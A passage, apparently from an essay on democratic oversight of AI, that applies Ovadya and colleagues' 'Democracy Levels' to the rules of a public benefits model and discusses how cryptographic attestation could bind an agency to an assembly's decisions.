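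Giving everyone control over everything would be slow and expensive, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that the number of decision-making bodies has to be limited. Individual accountability also protects people whom a majority might ignore. A vote could approve a benefits system that treats foreigners badly, and many of those foreigners could not take part in the vote. A claimant who is refused benefits needs a personal right of appeal whatever the public decides about the system.

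*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of "Democracy Levels", from L0 to L5, that describes how much decision-making power an authority has transferred to a democratic process, such as a citizens' assembly. The table applies these levels to the rules for the benefits model.

| Level | How citizens take part | What cryptographic evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
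| L0 | The agency decides alone | Proof that it followed its own rule |
| L1 | An assembly advises, and the agency interprets the advice | A record of the advice that nobody can alter |
| L2 | The assembly writes the rule, which takes effect unless the agency amends or vetoes it by a set procedure | A public log of amendments and vetoes |
| L3 | The assembly's rule is binding | Proof that the system applies that rule |
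| L4 | A set event, such as a new model, automatically starts a binding process | Proof that the model has changed, so the agency cannot avoid the process |
| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place | The same evidence, but for the bodies to define |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. Parliament's ban on using nationality binds the agency, but the company that trains the model might consult nobody. Ovadya and colleagues say that Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's public vote on principles, is arguably at L1. Anthropic later used one of the principles for a model it released.

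An authority can move up the levels only if it can bind itself technically or legally, and attestation is most useful for this. If a hash of the approved rule determined whether the benefits model could run, the agency could not quietly go back to an older version after the assembly had ended.

Ovadya and colleagues warn, however, that a higher level is not always better. If the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, making their decision binding commits everyone to a bad decision. An assembly with few foreign claimants might approve a rule that counts foreign bank accounts against people, and the proofs would then hold the agency to it until the next assembly met.
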